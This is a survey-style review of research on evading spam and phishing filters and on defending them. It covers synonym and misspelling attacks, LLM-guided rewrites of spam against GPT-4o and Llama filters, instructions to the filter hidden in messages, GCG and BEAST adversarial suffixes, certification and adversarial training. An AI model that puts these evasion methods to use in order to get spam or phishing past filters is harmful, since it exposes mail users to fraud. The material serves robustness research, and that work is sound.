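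Researchers are still working on the assumptions and the computing time. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) extends the model but still assumes that ties go against the filter. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies a similar model to four email collections, including Ling-Spam. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) addresses an easier case, in which both players' losses are squared errors.

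The choice between the two approaches depends on how much the owner knows about spammers. If the worst-case loss on a spam message is low enough, the filter blocks every permitted version of it, whatever the spammer's motives. A Stackelberg filter can lose less accuracy on legitimate mail because it prepares for fewer edits, but it may fail if the spammer's costs or aims differ from those assumed in training. Li and Vorobeychik repeatedly retrained filters and tested them against spammers who didn't behave as the training had assumed. The filters still performed well under several of these mismatches.

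### Why a short word list is easier to evade

Either approach can fail if the filter's features miss the edits that spammers prefer. Filters often use only the most informative words, to save computing time and reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data. But Li and Vorobeychik found in 2014 that this also helps spammers who replace one word with another.

The researchers tested this on email from Enron, training on 3,172 messages and testing on 2,000 in each of five rounds. They ranked words by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail, then trained four kinds of filter on between 5 and 1,000 of the top-ranked words. The simulated spammer used a version of Lowd and Meek's search, and in some tests could replace a word with a variant that differed by up to two letters.

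Without an attack, each filter typically gained little or nothing from using more than some best number of words. Under attack, that number tended to be higher, so a filter tuned only on ordinary mail would tend to use too few words. Substitutions increased the errors further, especially when the spammer had more variants to choose from.

Their simpler remedy, which gives interchangeable words one shared feature, often worked much better on the Enron mail than two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's game. It did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where even an ordinary SVM made few errors. Grouping words also discards any difference in how strongly they indicate spam, and it can't protect against a substitute that the filter's owner left out of the group.

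The second remedy is a Stackelberg game with many spammers. Each spam message in the training data represents what one spammer would ideally send. That spammer looks for the least-changed version that passes the filter, with limits on the number of test messages and the total amount of change, and sends the original if the search fails. The measure of change can take substitutions into account, so replacing "money" with "cash" can count as a smaller change than deleting one unrelated word and adding another.

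Li and Vorobeychik expressed this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They used two methods to make it small enough to solve. First, they grouped similar spam messages into about 100 clusters, each with one representative spammer. Second, they started with a few possible attacks and found the best weights against those. They then searched for new attacks on the resulting filter, added them to the problem, and repeated this until the search found no new attacks.

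The resulting filter outperformed every alternative in every comparison. When the researchers allowed the spammer more test messages, the filter gave nonzero weights to more words, as the earlier experiment would suggest. But the spammers in the main comparison were fairly weak, because they could send only 5 or 10 test messages, while Lowd and Meek's search for any good words took thousands.

The method is also too slow for a full vocabulary. In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik report that it can handle only dozens of features. Retraining repeatedly on new attacks worked nearly as well in their tests and could handle thousands.

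## Synonym swaps and small edits against neural spam filters

In a neural spam filter, a word's effect depends on the rest of the message, whereas a linear filter gives each word a fixed weight. The neural network converts each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and combines the vectors through several layers of calculation. "Free" might count heavily against a message that also mentions money, but hardly matter in "are you free tonight". A spammer therefore has to estimate which words matter in a particular message, then look for edits to those words that change how the filter classifies it.

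Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tried this on six neural filters:

- an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the words in order and carries a running summary forward
- an LSTM with an attention layer, which learns how much each word should count
- a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for telling patterns in runs of three words
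- a dense network, which feeds every word position into fully connected layers
- a transformer, which relates every word to every other word
- DistilBERT, a small transformer that had already learned from a large amount of general text

The mail came from three public collections: SpamAssassin (9,354 messages, about a quarter of them spam), Enron (33,716, about half spam) and TREC 2007 (75,419, about two thirds spam). The researchers first removed punctuation, numbers, links and very common words, which left the filters without the web addresses that much spam depends on. They then trained the filters on 80% of each collection and tested them on the rest.

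### Ranking the words

Hotoğlu and colleagues compared three ways of estimating which words matter. The replace-one score swaps a single word for a marker meaning "unknown word" and measures how much the filter's prediction changes. The spam weight ignores context by giving the LSTM filter one word alone and recording how strongly the filter classifies it as spam. The attention weight comes from inside the attention filter, so the attacker needs a model whose internals they can read, such as a copy they have trained. Hotoğlu and colleagues nevertheless describe all three as black-box methods, which need only the filter's scores.

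Choosing words by spam weight lowered accuracy the most. When the researchers replaced the chosen words in Enron mail with the unknown-word marker, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4% with spam weights, 82.5% with replace-one scores and 86.7% with attention weights. Spam weights also took less than a minute to compute, while replace-one scores took hours.

Surprisingly, choosing which words to change from a reusable list of suspicious words, which ignores context, worked best against filters that use context. One likely reason is that spam tends to contain many incriminating words. If a message has ten of them, replacing any one barely changes the filter's output, so the replace-one score is low for each.

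### Accuracy before and after the edits

The table shows percent accuracy on the Enron test mail. Hotoğlu and colleagues used spam weights to select 3% of the corpus for editing. For the character edits, they changed 30% of the letters in each selected word.

| Filter | Unaltered | Synonyms | Words deleted | Words made unknown | Characters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 96.3 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 64.4 |
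| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 97.4 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 97.1 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 77.1 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 96.8 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 79.4 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 96.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 93.8 | 81.3 | 55.4 | 63.7 |

About half of this mail is legitimate, so a filter that let all spam through would still be about 50% accurate. The LSTM and DistilBERT came close to that when the selected words were replaced with the unknown-word marker. A spammer can't send the marker itself, but a misspelling such as "m0rtgage" can have much the same effect.

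The researchers attribute most of the extra errors to spam passing as legitimate mail. If so, deleting words raised the number of spam messages that got past the LSTM from 39 to 2,333. But their tables list these errors as false positives instead of false negatives, and the totals for each kind of mail don't quite match the stated test set. The overall accuracy is therefore more reliable than the split between the two kinds of error.

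Replacing words with synonyms hardly helped the attacker, because many of the selected words had no synonym to swap in and the messages changed little. Antonyms harmed most of the filters even less, presumably for the same reason.

Adding a legitimate sentence to each spam message, which is close to a good word attack, also had a modest effect. Accuracy stayed between 91.2% and 98.4% for the LSTM, the dense network, the transformer and DistilBERT. The results for the other two filters include repeated rows that look like misprints. Adding a spam sentence to legitimate mail lowered accuracy much more, to 56.0% for the transformer, but spammers can't edit other people's messages.

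The results on SpamAssassin were similar, except that the transformer and DistilBERT resisted the attacks better. On TREC 2007 the researchers edited only 0.3% of the words, because that corpus is almost ten times as large. The attacks were less successful there.

They also had GPT-3.5, an older language model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from scratch. Of the filters trained on Enron mail, DistilBERT classified 71% of these correctly and the other five between 32% and 46%, which is worse than guessing. Since nobody had edited these messages to evade a filter, the result mainly shows how poorly filters trained on mail from the early 2000s classify a new style of writing.

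### The synonym search of 2018

Synonym swaps had been far more effective in an earlier experiment. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues were among the first to attack neural text classifiers. They attacked classifiers that filtered spam, detected fake news and judged whether a review was positive, typically replacing 10–30% of the words in a text.

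Their program looked up 15 candidate replacements for every word, using word vectors adjusted so that words with similar meanings lie close together. It tested each permitted replacement, kept the one that moved the filter's score furthest towards the wrong answer, and repeated the process on the new text. It stopped when the filter was at least 70% confident in the wrong answer, or when it had replaced half of the words. In a 100-word message, choosing a single replacement can require testing 1,500 versions.

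On TREC 2007 mail, this attack reduced the accuracy of an LSTM from 99.1% to 39.8% and of a CNN from 99.7% to 64.5%. Naive Bayes, which Dalvi and colleagues had already fooled with synonyms in 2004, fell from 97.1% to 15.1%. When the program picked replacements at random, all three filters stayed above 97%.

Random synonyms were almost harmless, so the damage came from the search. Hotoğlu and colleagues searched for the words to replace but do not describe searching among the possible synonyms, which may be another reason their swaps had so little effect.

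DeepWordBug, a program that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues published in 2018, misspells words to fool a filter. It introduced the replace-one score to rank words, and it makes small character edits to the top-ranked ones. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, it cut filter accuracy on Enron mail from 99% to 40%.

### Rewriting spam with a language model

A large language model can act as a spam filter without training on labelled mail if its owner asks it whether a message is spam. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two such filters, built on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

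They also used language models to write the attacks. In the "dynamic" version, one model generates an explanation of why the filter classified the message as spam, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the message. A fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the filter still detects the spam or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds of feedback. The "static" version gives one model fixed instructions, plus feedback after each attempt on whether the message passed the filter and stayed similar enough to the original.

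The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on a collection of text-message spam and a general spam collection. The last two rows show older methods the researchers ran for comparison.

| Attack | GPT-4o, text messages | GPT-4o, general spam | Llama-3-70B, text messages | Llama-3-70B, general spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic rewriting | 51.5 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
| Static rewriting | 25.3 | 44.1 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
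| Unguided typos, synonyms and paraphrases | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instructions to the filter hidden in the message | 0.0 | 0.7 | 38.1 | 67.3 |

In a smaller experiment, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) also found that unguided edits such as mild substitutions, changes in spacing and a short harmless phrase generally left a DistilBERT filter's spam scores high. The paper cautions that this doesn't show the filter would resist stronger attacks. The guided rewrites succeeded far more often because each attempt used the filter's previous output.

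A dynamic rewrite cost about 7 cents per message with GPT-4o, which is a lot for one email but almost nothing for an advertisement sent to a million people. Of the rewrites that got past GPT-4o, 86% of the text messages and 99% of the general spam also got past a third model that was not used to create them. Some of these would have passed anyway, since that model missed about 10% of unaltered spam.

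Sultana and colleagues tried three defences. The first was to look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, a method that works against gibberish. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary messages, it missed at least 94% of the spam rewritten to fool GPT-4o. Asking a language model to spot altered messages was no better, missing at least 92% of the rewritten spam for either filter. Paraphrasing each message before classifying it worked better, but caught only 14% to 40% of the spam that had got through.

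### Misspelled phishing emails

Character edits are easier to undo than rewrites because a spelling checker can reverse many of them. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues tested this with five conventional classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025). They altered 498 phishing emails with DeepWordBug and three similar programs, producing text such as "acc0unt l0cked".

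DeepWordBug succeeded against 97% of the emails that logistic regression had caught and 69% of those the neural network had caught. A more restricted program, which changed at most one character per word in a limited number of words, succeeded against only 8% and 6%, respectively.

The researchers then trained a second set of classifiers on mail that had gone through spelling correction and a program that separates words run together. They attacked these classifiers too, and put the successful attacks through the same cleaning before classifying them again. Logistic regression caught 94% of the emails that had fooled it, up from 16% without the extra cleaning. The neural network improved from 18% to 89%, but the support vector machine fell from 85% to 78%.

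These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attack programs chose their misspellings by testing the classifier without the corrector. An attacker who could test the whole system might find misspellings that the corrector leaves unchanged or turns into the wrong word.

The extra cleaning also made the neural network less precise on ordinary mail, where the share of blocked emails that were really phishing fell from 83.4% to 77.2%.

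### Whether it is still the same message

All these success rates assume that the edits leave the spammer's offer intact.

One loan advertisement from the 2018 experiments shows that word swaps can fool a filter but damage the message. The LSTM classified the original as spam with 100% confidence and the altered version as legitimate with 89% confidence. The altered message opens "your petition has been recognized thank you for your borrower petition". Replacing "application" with "petition" is clumsy, but a reader still understands that somebody has approved a request. Replacing "loan" with "borrower", however, removes the product being offered.

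Kuleshov and colleagues required the average word vector of the altered text to stay close to that of the original. To check grammar, they normally also required a language model to give the two texts about the same probability, but they dropped this for spam because so much of it was malformed to begin with. They showed 100 messages in both versions to five people each, who labelled 87% of the original mail and 93% of the altered mail correctly.

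This shows that people still recognised the spam, but not that the offer still meant the same thing to them. Odd wording is a sign of spam, so a swap that ruins an advertisement could make it easier for people to label as spam.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested two well-known synonym attacks on film and business reviews. Readers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler, which replaces words in order of importance, scored 3.28 on average, and a genetic algorithm scored 2.70. Neither reached 4, the score for "agree". Both programs had checked similarity automatically, but their limits were too loose.

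Morris and colleagues therefore tightened TextFooler's limits until readers did agree. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they raised the minimum between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They also required at least 0.98 between the whole texts and added a grammar checker. Against BERT, the larger model on which DistilBERT is based, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five collections. Readers' average ratings rose to about 4.

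The limit on individual words mattered most. Removing it returned success rates to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference. A more thorough search with a genetic algorithm didn't help much. On film reviews, it raised the success rate under the strict limits from 10.6% to 12.0%, but needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. Most of the original success had come from swaps that changed the meaning.

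*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) found the same problem in a larger survey that covered more attacks. In the survey, 378 people judged over 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine word-based attacks. The paper concluded that the edits changed how people understood the text and so failed in their purpose.

Neither of these studies used spam, and some of their standards are too strict for it. A spammer doesn't need good grammar or text that looks unedited, and can accept a swap like "petition" for "application". The success rate of synonym attacks on spam filters is probably between the loose and strict figures.

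Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an edited email is still spam. In their experiments, the edits that reduced the filters' accuracy most were also the most likely to spoil the message. Deleting the most spam-like words from an advertisement may remove any mention of the product. Inserting characters at the 30% setting turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost", which is much harder to read than "m0rtgage". Synonym swaps were the most likely to preserve the meaning, but they lowered the accuracy of five of the six filters by less than three percentage points.

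Rewriting by language models raises the same doubt, because a language model also judged the similarity. Sultana and colleagues read the output and found that many of the static rewrites against Llama-3-70B were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments, though Llama had scored them as highly similar. They recommended GPT-4o as the judge instead. The rewrites also often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. The researchers note that an attacker could restore these details by hand, but they didn't test whether the filters would then catch the spam.

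## Certificates that no permitted edit changes the verdict

A filter may survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) used 200 messages from the SpamAssassin collection to attack a neural spam filter that had gone through a form of adversarial training. Two programs that insert, delete and swap words lowered its accuracy only from 97% to 96%, but TextFooler, which only swaps words, lowered it to 51%.

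A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular message alters the filter's verdict. Certified accuracy is the share of test messages that the filter classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The share that the filter would classify correctly under every permitted change is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under the best attack anyone has tried.

### Covering every combination of swaps

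Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the first neural models with certificates against an attacker who may replace every word in a text with a similar one. Each word had up to eight permitted substitutes, chosen for closeness to it in a set of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. A language model ruled out swaps that made the text much less probable. Every substitute had to be one permitted for the original word, so the attacker couldn't gradually change the meaning through a chain of swaps.

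A ten-word message with five choices for each word, including the original word, has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, permitted versions. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ versions, far too many to test.

With a linear filter, nobody needs to test them. Suppose the filter from the mortgage example, which has a threshold of 1.0, gives these weights to the permitted words:

| Original word | Permitted choices and their weights | Lowest weight |
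|---|---|---|
| cheap | cheap 1.0, inexpensive 0.7, affordable 0.4 | 0.4 |
| mortgage | mortgage 1.5, loan 1.1 | 1.1 |
| now | now 0, today −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | 1.3 |

The message has 12 versions, and none can score below 1.3, so the filter blocks them all. The bound is exact, because "affordable loan today" scores 1.3. For the ten-word message, the same method looks up 50 weights instead of scoring almost ten million versions.

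### Why the bounds become loose

Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks. For each number in a word's vector, it records the lowest and highest values among the permitted words. From these intervals it calculates the lowest and highest values that each output of the first layer could take, then does the same for each later layer up to the final score. A weighted sum, for example, is highest when the positive weights multiply the highest values in their intervals and the negative weights multiply the lowest. If the whole interval for the final score is on the spam side of the threshold, the filter blocks every permitted version.

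Researchers had already used interval bound propagation on image classifiers. Jia and colleagues added rules for the multiplications in LSTMs and the attention scores in attention layers. Also in 2019, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* applied the method to single-character swaps as well as synonym swaps.

In a neural network the bounds are no longer exact, because the method treats the inputs to each layer as if they could vary independently, and the resulting errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose each word vector has two numbers, (1, 1) for "cheap" and (0, 0) for "affordable". The interval for each number is then 0 to 1, which also allows (1, 0), which is neither word's vector. If the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, the true result is 0 for both words, but the calculated interval is −1 to 1. If another layer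 doubles this difference in two places and the layer after that subtracts one result from the other, the true result is still 0, but the interval is now −4 to 4.

Loose bounds never certify a message that an attacker could disguise with permitted swaps, but they can fail to certify a safe one. For an ordinary convolutional network, they certified almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to minimise a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the intervals allowed. This is the robust optimisation used for linear filters, except that an upper bound replaces the exact worst case.

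During training, the network learned to transform its word vectors so that similar words fitted into narrow intervals. Without this step, the researchers couldn't raise certified accuracy above 52.2%. They also widened the intervals gradually, because using the full width from the start lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points.

Giving all similar words the same vector, much as Li and Vorobeychik gave interchangeable words one shared feature, would be simpler but would also merge words with opposite meanings. This is because similar words form chains, in which each word is similar to the next but the first and last may not be similar at all. Jia and colleagues found that merging every chain would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

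### Certified and measured accuracy in 2019

The main test was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows results for the convolutional network on 1,000 reviews. The attack was a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and combined promising versions of a review.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, with four random permitted versions of each review added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
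| Training on the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network trained on the bound, the true figure must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower accuracy by at most another 0.8 percentage points. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the network trained on random versions. The certified figure for an LSTM was lower, at 63.0%, possibly because the intervals widen over the long chain of steps in which an LSTM processes a text.

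Training on the bound reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it larger didn't help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. After training, checking whether 1,000 reviews could be certified took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

These networks were small, and the method has not scaled well to larger ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain useful interval bounds for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) says that interval methods don't suit models that read text as characters or pieces of words, as most language models do.

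### Voting on shortened copies

Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the model's verdicts. The filter's owner makes many randomly altered copies of a message, runs the model on each, and takes the majority verdict. Some versions mask words or replace them with synonyms. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that deletes random parts of the input, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text.

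Suppose each copy loses each word with probability p, and a spammer has swapped r words. A copy loses all r of them with probability pʳ, and it then contains no trace of the attack. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − pʳ, can vote differently because of the swaps. If a share q of the original message's copies voted "spam", the majority verdict is certain to survive when

q − (1 − pʳ) > 1/2

If the classifier labels every copy of the original "spam", q is 1 and the condition becomes pʳ > 1/2. When 90% of words are deleted, p is 0.9. Because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, no six swaps can change the verdict, but seven might. If the classifier labels only 95% of the copies "spam", the guarantee covers five swaps.

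Adding words leads to a similar condition. A copy of the longer message loses all r added words with probability pʳ, and is then like a copy of the original. The filter therefore classifies at least pʳ × q of the copies as spam, and the limit is again six words if it classified every copy of the original as spam. Removing words helps the spammer least. Any copy of the shortened message could also have come from the original, so if the filter classifies every copy of the original as spam, it does the same for every copy of the shortened message.

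Huang and colleagues proved that swaps are the worst case, so a certificate for six swaps also covers any mixture of six swaps, additions and deletions. This improves on certificates that cover only swaps, which a spammer can get around by inserting one word. In one example from SpamAssassin, an attack program fooled an unprotected filter by inserting two words into a spam message. The smoothed filter's certificate for that message covered three edits.

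Nobody can run the model on every possible copy, so the researchers used 1,000 random copies to choose the verdict and another 4,000 to estimate q. Because q is an estimate, each certificate holds with 95% confidence, whereas a proof from interval bounds is certain.

They tested the method on 2,378 SpamAssassin messages averaging 228 words. They trained the underlying model, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on shortened messages. The largest possible certificate in the table comes from the formula above with a unanimous vote.

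| Share of words deleted | Average number of words left | Accuracy on unaltered mail | Largest possible certificate | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 98.0% | none | none |
| 50% | 114 | 98.2% | 0 edits | 0 edits |
| 80% | 46 | 97.8% | 3 edits | 3 edits |
| 90% | 23 | 97.8% | 6 edits | 6 edits |
| 95% | 11 | 97.8% | 13 edits | 10 edits |
| 99% | 2 | 84.2% | 68 edits | 25 edits |

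The filter was almost as accurate with eleven random words from a message as with the whole message. That suggests SpamAssassin is an easy collection, in which spam and legitimate mail differ in most of their wording. Film reviews, in which a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning, were harder. With 90% of words deleted, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median certificate covered only two edits.

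The smoothed filter also did well against real attacks, which could make more than six edits. TextFooler reduced the unprotected filter's accuracy to 36.2%, but the smoothed filter's only to 95.5%. The 95.5% figure is weaker evidence than a certificate because each attack had a ten-minute limit, and the researchers counted any attack that ran out of time as a failure.

The filter's owner may want stronger certificates for spam than for legitimate mail. *RS-Del* allows this with an adjustable voting threshold. Suppose the filter blocks a message whenever more than a quarter of its copies look like spam. With 90% of words deleted, the certificate for a spam message whose copies all look like spam covers 13 added words instead of six. But the filter also blocks any legitimate message that looks like spam in more than a quarter of its copies.

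### Larger certificates and their cost

A long message can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel, the method in Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper, varies the share it deletes with message length. The basic form deletes 90% of the words in SpamAssassin messages of average length or less, and keeps about 23 words of each longer one. A spammer can change the deletion rate by making a message longer or shorter, so the certificate has to allow for every possible number of additions, deletions and swaps. A refined form, AdaptDel+, uses the training mail to choose how many words to keep for each range of lengths.

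On SpamAssassin, the average certificate covered 5.0 edits with a fixed deletion rate of 90%, 6.3 with AdaptDel and 12.4 with AdaptDel+. Accuracy on unaltered mail was 97.8%, 97.7% and 96.9%, respectively. Much of the improvement seems to come from deleting more words. When AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate was raised to 95%, its certificates covered 11.6 edits on average and its accuracy was still 97.7%.

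The unprotected filter was 98.0% accurate, so AdaptDel+ made about 110 more mistakes per 10,000 messages. The accuracy figures don't separate missed spam from blocked legitimate mail. Other kinds of smoothing have reduced accuracy much more. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms, lowered a model's accuracy on ordinary text from 96% to 82%.

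Smoothing is also slow. AdaptDel+ took about 1.9 seconds to classify and certify each SpamAssassin message on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, one processor would need about three weeks for a million messages. A mail provider could save time by certifying only a sample of messages to measure how robust its filter is. But it would still have to take a vote on every incoming message, because the guarantee applies to the majority verdict, not the model's verdict on the full text.

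Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid the copies. They train a convolutional network so that one edit can change its output by only a limited amount, then calculate how many edits it would take to reverse the verdict. This needs a single run of the model and is about 10,000 times faster than existing methods, but it certified only 38.8% of news items against one edit and 13.9% against two. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute for smoothing certificates, including one for inserted words, that needs less computation than the roughly 2,000 runs it assumes are usual.

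Recent work also extends smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones before taking a vote. *CertMoE* (2026) covers models that use only some of their parts to process each piece of text, and warns that its results "should not be interpreted as robustness against arbitrary text attacks".

### A paragraph of good words

A certificate for synonym swaps may cover 10³¹ versions of an advertisement, but they all have the same number of words as the original, so it gives no protection against a paragraph of good words added to the end. The certificate also depends on the list of permitted swaps. If the list omits "m0rtgage", the certificate doesn't cover one of the easiest ways to disguise the message. Adding more swaps can reduce the filter's accuracy for little benefit, as when "borrower" is allowed to replace "loan", a swap that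 ruins the advertisement.

Certificates based on the number of edits cover added words, but not a whole paragraph of them. To guarantee a verdict against 100 added words, a filter with a fixed deletion rate would have to delete over 99.3% of each message, leaving fewer than two words of an average SpamAssassin email. Adding 100 words is not extreme, since Lowd and Meek's spammer needed more than that when guessing which words to add.

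*PhishSigma++* (2026) tested much heavier padding. Its attack added text from legitimate emails to phishing messages until that text made up as much as 80% of the body, or 400 added words for a 100-word message. Detection collapsed in filters that relied mainly on the text, including SpamBayes. The paper's own filter uses relations between entities in an email, and its detection rate fell by less than one percentage point. This is a measured result for one kind of padding, and a different attack might do better.

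Smoothing would reduce accuracy less if the filter's owner knew which words the attacker had added. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) compared the two cases on a classifier that reads text and images together. Corrupting a quarter of the whole text at random lowered accuracy from 100% to 32%, while corrupting a quarter of an appended section lowered it only to 95%. But a spammer can put good words anywhere in a message, so an email filter can't assume that they come at the end.

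The spam filters that Fleshman and colleagues trained without negative weights are guaranteed to resist any number of added words, but the restriction makes them much less accurate. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) applies the same restriction to a neural network that detects malicious software, so that adding a feature can never make a malicious program look harmless. But the restriction does not protect against a spammer who respells "mortgage", because that removes a word with a positive weight.

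## Adversarial training of language-model spam classifiers

Certificates cover only a few edits or slow the filter down. A filter's owner can give up the proof and instead use adversarial training, which trains the filter against the most damaging edits that a search program can find. Nobody can calculate the worst permitted change to a message exactly when the filter is a large neural network, so the program looks for a bad one, and the owner trains the network on the changed message with its correct label. These two steps alternate, as in Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's retraining program. The method comes from image classification. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) recounts that Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and Madry and colleagues in 2017 used it there against attacks calculated from a classifier's own gradients.

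The program may miss the worst change, so the loss it finds can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues' interval bounds can be higher than that loss but never lower.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how well adversarial training works on language models of very different sizes, using six classification tasks that included spam detection. Most of the researchers worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post about an earlier version of the work, FAR.AI explained that it chose classification because correct behaviour is clearly defined, since the model's label is either right or wrong.

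### Turning a language model into a spam filter

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Howe and colleagues replaced the last layer of each model, which scores every possible next token, with one that scores only the two labels. They then trained each model on 20,000 labelled examples. For the spam task, they used the Enron emails that Hotoğlu and colleagues had used in their attacks, and put an instruction before each email to decide whether it was spam.

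The main tests used ten models from the Pythia family, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. The researchers also used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a more capable family. On unaltered mail, the smallest Pythia classifier was at least 98% accurate and the largest at least 99%, so increasing the model's size about 1,500 times made little difference to ordinary filtering.

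### Three ways to choose a suffix

Each attack added a suffix, a short run of tokens after the email, without changing the email itself. This resembles a good word attack, except that the program picks the tokens for one message.

The simplest attack, RandomToken, draws ten tokens at random and tests them, then repeats this with ten new tokens until the classifier makes a mistake or the attempts run out. It needs only the classifier's decisions.

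The strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs the classifier's weights. It starts with ten arbitrary tokens and repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the gradient, which estimates how replacing each token would affect the classifier's loss, and lists the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
2. It picks 128 single replacements from these lists and runs the classifier on each resulting message.
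3. It keeps the version that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

The second step is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Ten repetitions test 1,280 suffixes. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would allow about 6 × 10⁴⁴ suffixes of that length, so the search relies heavily on the gradient to narrow down which suffixes to test.

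The third attack, BEAST, builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. At each step it keeps seven partial suffixes, gets seven possible next tokens for each from a small language model, and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49 suffixes. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

Howe and colleagues reported the attack success rate, counting only messages that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

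### Larger models were not reliably harder to fool

Before adversarial training, larger spam classifiers were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and larger Qwen2.5 models were no more robust than smaller ones. Size improved robustness much more on film reviews, where GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest.

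The attacker's effort had a more regular effect. Howe and colleagues measured effort in compute, the number of arithmetic operations, and found that the results roughly fitted

success rate / (1 − success rate) = b × (attack compute)ᵃ

where a and b depend on the classifier and the attack. If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds of success. That raises a success rate of 2% to about 4%, or one of 50% to 67%.

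With GCG on spam, a was generally smaller for larger Pythia models, so extra effort helped the attacker less. With BEAST, the trend on the same task was the opposite. Whether larger filters are safer therefore depends on the attack as well as the task.

### The training loop

Adversarial training started from the finished classifiers. Each round had four steps:

1. Attack 200 messages from the training data, using the current classifier, and add the results to a pool.
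2. Assemble 1,000 training examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the unaltered data.
3. Train the classifier on these examples.
4. Save a copy for testing.

The first round therefore used 200 attacked messages and 800 unaltered ones, and rounds from the fourth on used 800 attacked and 200 unaltered. Once the pool held more than 800 messages, the program favoured recent ones and those with the highest loss. Because the pool keeps older attacks, it should help prevent the swings in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated contest.

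The researchers ran GCG for 8 repetitions per message at the start of training and 64 by the end, because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in later rounds. They trained the largest model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60 to spend similar amounts of compute on each model.

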